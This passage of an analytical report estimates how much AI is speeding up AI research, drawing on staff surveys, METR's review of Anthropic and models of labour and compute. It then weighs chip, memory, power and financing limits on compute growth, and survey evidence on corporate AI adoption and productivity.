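In METR's survey, the median respondent also estimated an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR's trial measured a slowdown in the period of the first estimate, though in a different group of people. If uplift grew from 1.3 to 2 in a year when the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 14 points, each point added about 3% to uplift, far below the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

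There are several reasons to distrust the survey's numbers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

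The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from a Slack poll of about 130 people, which the company published in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the company's report on its tests of the model). In the same document, Anthropic put the effect on its overall progress "well short of" a doubling, because AI was helping with engineering more than with research judgement. In a separate survey, only 4 of 18 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three more months of work on the software around it.

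METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It argued that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and people are bad at answering questions of this kind.

### From faster tasks to faster projects

A company's staff can report a fourfold gain while its overall progress speeds up much less, because AI doesn't help equally with everything. Suppose AI makes 40% of the work on a project ten times faster and leaves the other 60% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 64, with 60 for the unchanged part and 4 for the rest, so it runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 40% instantly, the project would run only 1.7 times as fast.

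This calculation assumes the project still needs the same mix of work. In practice, people do more of whatever has become easier. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) tries to estimate how much more research this represents.

Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding and half thinking, and each piece of code was useful only with a matching amount of thinking. With instant coding, the researcher could think all day and do at most twice as much of both. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that additional code is useful without as much additional thinking, or that some of it isn't useful.

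If researchers divide their time sensibly, Kwa's simplest model gives an uplift equal to the square root of eight, about 2.8. The uplift hardly changes if code and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes for each other. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5.

Kwa's estimate could be too high. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a given task when they could use AI. If that is also true at Anthropic, the estimate drops to about 2. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun, or build tools that nobody needs. The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with coding. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

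Records from OpenAI also suggest a gain but don't establish its size. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had language models estimate how long each contribution would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI considers these estimates an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

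The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI is also hard to interpret. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, and it may still be small. The rise is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers find the agents worth the compute. But it measures an input to research, so it is weak evidence of how much faster the company's algorithms improve.

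Research needs compute as well as labour, so it speeds up by less than researchers' output does. To estimate the overall speedup, Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suggests raising the gain in labour to the power of 0.55. By this rule, researchers who get 2.5 times as much done speed up research about 1.7 times, and they would need to get about 3.5 times as much done to double its pace.

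### The pace of progress at Anthropic

A different approach is to measure how fast AI models improve. To assess Anthropic, METR sent a small team to the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

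METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the estimates of uplift. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, as METR tentatively estimates, it has made overall progress 1.8 times as fast. By the same reasoning as Cotra's, software alone would have to improve 2.6 times as fast to have this effect. If Greenblatt's rule applies to software research, that would take almost six times as much research labour, more than even Anthropic's staff reported. Starting from the 1.4 figure instead, the same calculation gives about 2.5 times as much labour, which matches Kwa's estimate.

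This is some reason to prefer the lower figure, but not a strong one. The rule of thumb could be wrong, and AI may improve models in ways the calculation leaves out, such as producing better training data. METR also saw the redacted evidence, which outsiders cannot weigh.

Anthropic came close to reporting that AI had doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk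 of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that neither scarce compute nor diminishing returns has stopped AI from speeding up research, but it doesn't show whether they would if a company's supply of chips stopped growing.

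### Experiments that would vary labour and compute separately

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that someone should test this directly by varying compute and research labour separately.

In a simple version of the random assignment that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, similar teams would get the usual resources, twice the labour, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling either alone achieves little but doubling both achieves a lot, labour and compute are complements. But an experiment this small would probably not settle the argument. In the standard formula with equal weights, doubling labour alone makes research 1.33 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and 1.41 times as fast if it is 1. Differences between the teams could easily hide that gap, even though the speed-up from adding labour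 alone has a limit only in the first case.

A larger change would be more informative. A company can't give a team ten times as many equally good researchers for a few months, but it can take away 90% of the team's chips, which produces the same ratio of labour to compute. By the same formula, the team would keep 18% of its speed if the elasticity is 0.5 and 32% if it is 1. A company could also vary labour by giving some teams ten times the usual budget for running AI agents. That would test the kind of labour that a software explosion would use, though only at the agents' current level of ability.

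Any such experiment would be expensive and hard to interpret. Teams share discoveries, so a breakthrough in one group would also help the others. Progress is hard to measure because an idea may not improve results until next year's model. In a short trial, a team that suddenly lost its chips would have little time to find ways of working without them, so compute would look more essential than it is in the long run.

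### What people still do

In the studies above, people still chose the problem and decided how to measure success. In the NanoGPT contest, a person also had to reject improvements that satisfied the rules but had no real use.

People are clearly doing a smaller share of the coding than before. At Anthropic, code per contributor rose from 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. It is less clear that people are handing over research judgement. Claude's improvement from 50% to 64% on Anthropic's test suggests that they could hand over some of it, but the results on *TASTE* suggest that they shouldn't yet trust models to choose between research proposals.

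By Amdahl's law, the share of research work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. As that share shrinks, each further task that AI learns to do raises the limit by more. Cutting the share from 60% to 50% raises the maximum speed from about 1.7 to 2 times the original, while cutting it from 12% to 2% raises the maximum from about 8 to 50 times.

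## Measurements of chips, power and investment

Nearly all the evidence on how fast AI improves comes from companies whose supply of chips was growing several-fold a year. If that growth slows, more of the progress has to come from better software. How soon the growth slows depends on chip factory capacity, electricity supply and how long investors keep funding it.

### How fast compute is growing

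The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but Epoch AI finds that it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total will soon grow 2.5-fold a year too, because a total can't grow faster than the additions to it for long. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of its measurements, put the total's growth over a year at 2.6-fold. Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

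The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate (range 4 to 6). They have grown faster than the chip supply partly because the leading developers have taken a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power rose even more, about 17-fold in those two years, because newer chips do more work per watt, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

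A company can't increase its share of the world's AI compute forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they reach about 80% within five years. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach that share in three. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world total.

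### What the chips do

In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and half to run its products. If the 2024 split described earlier still held, final training runs took about a tenth of the research half and experiments took the rest. Experiments include any training that did not directly produce a released model, so some of them are large. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models.

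These figures imply that about 5% of the company's compute goes to final training runs, 45% to experiments and 50% to customers. If its supply of chips stopped growing, it could still make a one-time gain by reallocating the chips it has. Shutting down its products could roughly double the compute for experiments. Devoting every chip to training could instead make its final runs up to 20 times as large, which is less than two years of growth at the historical rate.

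### From the chip factory to the grid

An AI data centre needs processors, memory, a building and electricity, and a shortage of any one of them can leave the others idle.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most leading AI processors. Its most advanced production lines are full, and so are the packaging lines that join each processor to its memory. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that Nvidia and other chip designers were still short of supply in July.

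Memory looks even scarcer. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, and the big manufacturers have moved production lines to it from the ordinary memory used in phones and laptops. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the contract price of a standard 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last until the middle of 2027 and doesn't expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. SK Hynix, one of the three largest manufacturers, expects the shortage to last until 2030.

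Both companies profit when customers fear running out, which is a reason to discount their forecasts, but buyers seem to believe them. Han (2026) reports in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that by August, manufacturers had already finished much of their negotiation over who would get memory in 2027. Intel's chief executive also thinks 2027 could be worse than 2026, according to Fan (2026) in *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*.

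So far the memory shortage has hurt phone makers more than AI companies, because AI companies can pay more. The research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7% this year. AI can therefore grow faster than memory production by taking memory from other products. But servers for AI and large companies already use most of the working memory that factories make, so AI's memory use can't double many more times this way. New factories should reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the industry could then have too much capacity. If that happens, the shortage will have only delayed AI's growth.

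Electricity has the longest lead times. A data centre takes one to three years to build, but the grid infrastructure behind it can take five to 15, according to Mercer's *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records that some of the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Large transformers, which lower a power line's voltage to a level a building can use, take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the largest take an average of 144, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey cited in Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026).

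Developers shorten the wait by ordering early. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. A 128-week delivery time then causes no delay if the developer predicted demand correctly. But an intelligence explosion might create demand that nobody had predicted two years earlier, and then the full delay would apply.

Developers can also avoid the grid by generating power on site. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect on-site generators to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. They report that the shortage of large turbines was easier to get around than many had feared, because other companies supplied engines and fuel cells.

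The same analysts expect the United States to add 21 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030, so annual additions would grow by about 41% a year. Computing power per watt is rising at about the same rate, judging by the largest single sites. Epoch AI finds that computing capacity at these sites has doubled every seven months and electrical power every ten. Together, these rates imply that new American computing capacity would roughly double each year. That is slower than the 2.5-fold annual growth of recent years, even though the forecast is optimistic about electricity.

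Memory will probably remain the scarcest input until at least 2028. Gas engines can replace a grid connection at extra cost, but an AI processor can't run without memory, and nobody can build a memory factory in a few months. If new factories catch up with demand, electricity may become the tighter limit again.

### Local opposition

Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first quarter of 2026 amid local opposition. On 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

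The number of cancelled projects doesn't measure how much capacity the country lost. The five sites that developers are building for Anthropic average about 290 megawatts. If the 20 cancelled projects were that large, they would total 5.7 gigawatts, or about a quarter of what the United States is adding in 2026. That would be a lot for three months, but the projects may have been much smaller, and many would not have opened for years. Developers may also move some of them to friendlier counties.

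Moving takes time, though, because a site with a large power connection and permits is much harder to find than empty land. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) describes opposition, along with shortages of skilled workers and equipment, as a threat even to projects backed by large technology companies. So far, opposition has slowed the build-out and made it more expensive in particular places. It would lower the national growth rate if it spread to most of the places with spare power, and the November votes are some evidence that it is spreading.

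### Who pays

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole and more in 2027. Some of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more computing power. Renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30% more in May than at the start of the year, whereas chips that provide a given amount of computing have usually become cheaper over time.

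Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because its suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. In this case at least, the physical supply chain limited Microsoft more than finance did.

Capital spending is also using up more of the companies' cash. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations grew by 23%. If those trends continued, the five companies' combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet (Google's parent) would reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Both reached it sooner. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more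 cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, although a fine and a large inventory bill added to Google's shortfall. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies together still had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

Companies are covering the difference with outside financing. FactSet (2026) describes a general move towards borrowing, share sales and leases. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

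AI developers such as Anthropic have much less cash, so they depend more on outside financing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme.

About $34.5 billion of the debt is for chips. Investors lend this money to a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies them, has promised to cover most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and ranks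 behind the rest for repayment. The remaining $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers. That seems right for 2026, but the deal is weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic than its size suggests, because most of the lenders are relying on Broadcom's guarantee. Guarantees of this kind also tend to fail when lenders need them most. If demand for AI collapsed, Broadcom would lose chip sales just as lenders asked it to pay.

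Smaller companies may find it harder to raise money. An article in The Information, introducing a discussion with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, calls capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. At that price, the 84 gigawatts forecast for 2030 would cost more than $4 trillion.

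### How far the spending depends on expectations

The BIS, a bank owned by the world's central banks, says the boom can last only if AI companies meet high expectations for their earnings. It notes that share prices are far above what debt markets imply. Shareholders profit if AI revenue grows enormously, while lenders earn the same interest however much it grows and care mostly about the risk of losing their money.

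Investors' expectations can change quickly. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in October, its worst day ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Investors were worried about slowing growth in its search business as well as the cost of AI. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its free cash flow over twelve months went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Both companies still plan to spend more in 2027.

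A loss of investor confidence would probably stop the growth in spending before it stopped the spending itself. If investors refused to provide more money, the four large companies could still pay for roughly their present spending from their own operations, but they could not keep increasing it by 70% a year. Anthropic and OpenAI would be in more trouble, since they already depend on outside investors.

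Even flat spending would add many chips. Suppose a company's compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, as it historically has. If the company freezes its budget and keeps its old chips running, its compute still grows 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. Growth eventually settles at 1.3-fold a year.

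### Running out of GDP

Another objection is that AI investment can't grow several times faster than the economy for long, because it would eventually take up all of GDP.

In an analysis reprinted in World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity*, the think tank Bruegel projected training costs forward from their trend up to 2023. If the trend continued, a single model would cost $60 billion to train in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, which Bruegel called implausible.

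Epoch AI's version uses total spending. Worldwide capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, equal to about 3% of American GDP or almost 1% of the world's. The table assumes that spending is $1 trillion in 2027 and, again, that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year.

| Yearly growth in new computing power | Yearly growth in spending needed | Spending in 2030 | Share of today's US GDP |
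|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.1-fold | $29 trillion | 87% |
| 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold | $16 trillion | 49% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | $7 trillion | 21% |
| 1.5-fold | 1.15-fold | $1.5 trillion | 5% |

The first two rows are unaffordable unless AI has already transformed the economy by 2030. The third would be extraordinary, though the cost would be spread across the whole world. Therefore, either the build-out must slow within a few years or AI must make the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI draws the same conclusion.

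This is a strong argument against assuming that compute will keep growing at its past rate. But it limits growth rather than capability, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stall. The limit also applies only after several more years of rapid growth, so someone could accept all the figures in the table and still expect the software loop to take off in 2028.

### Forecasts if compute growth slows

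Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how a compute slowdown would affect AI's abilities, as measured by METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Efficiency follows the Jones equation, with experimental compute as the only research input.

Compute therefore affects progress in two ways, by making training runs larger and by allowing more of the experiments that improve the software. Since both the horizon and OpenAI's compute grew exponentially from 2018 or 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If compute doubled every year instead of quadrupling, the horizon would take twice as long to double.

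They then project progress using OpenAI's plans for spending on compute up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this projection, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029, as it would on the old trend. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after growth slows.

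Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. A given percentage increase in training compute lengthened the horizon by a similar percentage in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. The benefit seemed to shrink a little for the largest models. If that is real, the delays would be much longer, with week-long tasks, for example, arriving seven years late instead of two.

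The dates are probably too late, because they start from a horizon that doubles every seven months. Tadepalli uses a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or roughly sevenfold growth a year, while OpenAI's compute only quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. The two figures cover different sets of AI models, but the gap suggests that something besides compute was speeding up progress, which the main model does not allow for.

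An appendix to the forecast adds research labour. Halving the growth rate of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But this assumes that labour grows 1.6-fold a year, like OpenAI's staff. AI agents could make it grow much faster, and the forecast explicitly applies only until a software loop takes off.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much faster labour would have to grow. Suppose research effort is one third labour and two thirds compute, which is roughly in line with an older estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' salaries made up a third of the cost of developing a model. Let r be 1, and let the two inputs combine as in the formula with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Then, in the long run,

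yearly growth in software efficiency = (growth in labour)^(1/3) × (growth in compute)^(2/3).

If labour and compute both triple every year, software efficiency also triples. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year while labour still triples, software efficiency grows about 1.9-fold a year (1.44 from labour × 1.31 from compute).

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in labour | Long-run yearly growth in software efficiency |
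|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.9-fold |
| None | 3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 12-fold | 3-fold |
| None | 27-fold | 3-fold |

Training runs would also grow more slowly. The yearly gain in software efficiency multiplied by training compute would fall from ninefold to 2.8-fold, so a year's progress at the old rate would take a little over two years.

Software progress would slow gradually. At β = 1, efficiency would still be growing 2.3-fold per year one year after the change. At β = 0.25, it would take four years to slow to that rate. A company might therefore lose most of its growth in compute without its algorithmic progress slowing much for some time.

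### Running the loop on installed chips

People who expect a software explosion can accept all of these limits and still argue that it could run on existing chips, which a shortage of memory or electrical transformers would not take away. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the five leading developers had the equivalent of about six million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, at the end of 2025. One million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4's.

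AI agents could also supply the labour growth required in the table. Better hardware is already making them cheaper to run, apart from any gains in software. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips also have better memory and faster connections.

Now suppose that AI does all the research labour in this example. The amount of labour then grows with both the number of chips and the efficiency of the software. Suppose also that better software doesn't reduce the compute needed for experiments. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, software efficiency grows 1.8-fold a year in the long run, no faster than it did with human labour tripling every year. If compute stops growing, progress fades, because each doubling of software efficiency adds only a third of a doubling to research effort.

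If the compute needed per experiment instead falls as fast as the software improves, progress continues at a steady exponential rate on a fixed stock of chips and accelerates with any growth in compute. Because chips are already installed, a software loop doesn't need new factories to start, but whether it continues still depends on r and on how much compute useful experiments need.

The company would also have to keep paying for its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Anthropic's lenders expect lease payments for five years. If the company moved the chips that serve customers over to research, it would lose the revenue they bring in and have to find the money elsewhere. A company that expected to end up with a far better model might be able to afford this for a few months. If the loop took several years, the company would still depend on customers and investors to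 fund it.

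## Surveys and company records of corporate adoption

A software loop that takes several years needs money from customers, and most companies are not yet large customers. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and about nine in ten executives in a four-country survey report that it has not affected their company's productivity. These figures are good evidence that AI is changing most workplaces slowly, but it is less clear that this holds back AI research.

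### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau runs the largest survey. Its sample has about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, and each panel answers every 12 weeks (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). The bureau asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks in "any of its business functions". In the latest results, 25.0% said they had, and 28.2% expected to use AI within six months (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026).

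Large companies are more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the survey up to early October and found that 41% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. The gap between industries is even wider. Over 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, while the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that about 14% of retailers did in May.

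Surveys of workers give higher figures. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports a daily figure of 13% in February, from a survey of 23,717 employees.

Surveys of managers give the highest adoption figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% of their firms used AI. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for the consulting firm McKinsey, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business.

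### Why the figures differ

Most of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question and whom they count. Four answers describe American businesses at about the same time, around the end of 2025:

| Measure | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Census Bureau, AI used to produce goods or services | About 10% |
| Census Bureau, AI used in any business function | 18% |
| The same, with each business weighted by its number of employees | 32% |
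| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | 78% |

The first two rows differ because the bureau broadened its question in November 2025. The old wording left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% under the old wording, then jumped to about 18% under the new one. Most of that jump comes from the change in wording, so joining the two series would make adoption appear to boom suddenly.

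The 18% and 32% figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. Weighting matters so much because businesses differ in size. If a town has one company of 500 people that uses AI and nine shops of ten people each that don't, only 10% of its businesses use AI, but 85% of its workers have an employer that does.

Weighting accounts for only part of the gap between 18% and 78%. The rest probably comes from the two-week window, who answers, and what they count as use. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* also attributes most of the difference between surveys to measurement.

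Gallup's figure also depends on the time window. An employee who uses AI on four days a year counts as a user for Gallup, but only about 15% of such people would report using it if asked about the last two weeks. McKinsey's respondents describe their whole organisation, so a bank with 50,000 staff counts as a user if one department uses AI regularly. Of these respondents, 36% work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

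Payment records, unlike surveys, don't depend on what people remember. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an index by the payments company Ramp, in which 55.9% of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. But the index covers only businesses in Ramp's transaction data, and these businesses may be keener on new software than most. It also misses free tools and counts subscriptions that nobody uses.

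The Census Bureau's figure is the best guide to how many businesses use AI, because its sample is very large and represents small firms properly. Gallup's figure for daily use is a better guide to how much work involves AI. Neither measures how much companies spend on AI, which is what matters for the supply of chips.

The trend in corporate AI adoption is clearer than its level. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use at the largest American companies seemed to be falling. Willison updated the chart a year later and found that, under the survey's new wording, use at these companies had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. Businesses adopted AI about as quickly as they had expected in the first half of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), but by late 2026 the share using it was 2.3 percentage points higher than they had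 predicted six months before.

The next few readings may be harder to interpret because in October the bureau followed an executive order and began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The 25% figure probably includes answers to the new question. It is only 0.4 points above the previous reading, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

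### Productivity and profit

Executives report that AI has so far had little measurable effect on their businesses. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% reported no effect on sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The average productivity gain was 0.29%, counting firms with no gain, according to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). In a Census Bureau survey, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their number of employees in the previous six months.

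In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Only 6% both attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

These answers are compatible, because people use AI for only a small part of the week. American employees in the four-country study used it for an average of about 1.8 hours a week. If each hour of use saves 15 minutes, an employee saves 27 minutes, or 1.1% of a 40-hour week. An executive would struggle to detect that saving in sales figures, which move by more than 1% for many other reasons. The company also gains nothing measurable if the employee spends the 27 minutes improving a presentation.

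"No effect" may therefore often mean an effect too small to notice, but it still rules out a large one. If AI had raised sales per employee by 10% at most companies, fewer than nine in ten executives would have missed it.

Layoff announcements are a worse guide. Lichtenberg reports that American employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May but only 1,265 in October. The numbers depend on which companies are cutting jobs and what reason they prefer to give, so they can fall thirtyfold without a matching fall in AI's usefulness.

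### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described a similar delay. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade.

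In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor but kept the shaft. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But that required a new factory, and owners were reluctant to abandon an old one that still made money. They also had to wait for cheap power from electric utilities and for engineers who knew how to design such a plant.

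Like those owners with their first motor, many companies have adopted AI without redesigning their work around it. Gallup found in May 2026 that only 14% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done there. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the 6% with the largest gains said they had fundamentally redesigned some of their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Accenture, another consulting firm, found that changes to companies' processes were "lagging behind" their use of AI, ITPro reports.

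Both firms sell advice on reorganising companies, so they have a reason to blame poor organisation. McKinsey's most successful group also has only 92 people, and companies may redesign their work because AI is already benefiting them. But the explanation fits what office work involves. Suppose an insurer wants AI to settle claims. The records may be in several systems with incompatible formats. Someone has to decide which claims the AI may settle alone, and staff who used to process claims have to learn to spot errors in work they didn't do. A better model helps with some of this, but the insurer is still liable when the model wrongly refuses a claim.

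Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) how such a reorganisation can lower measured productivity before raising it. Suppose 100 people at a company sell $10 million of services a year. Five of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI, and sales fall to $9.5 million. Sales per employee drop by 5%, although the company has built something valuable that its accounts don't record. The next year all 100 people go back to selling, and the new process brings in $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 16% that year, although sales are only 10% higher than at the start. The dip and the rise look like a J when plotted over time.

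Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the unrecorded investments that went with computers would put American productivity in 2017 almost 16% above the official figure.

The J-curve explains how a useful technology could show no gains for years, but a useless one would show none either, so the absence of gains isn't evidence that a company is at the bottom of a J-curve. Better evidence would be a rise in the share of companies that redesign their work, followed a year or two later by a rise in the share with higher profits. In McKinsey's survey, 44% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up AI across the business, up from 38% a year earlier, but the share with higher profits has not changed.

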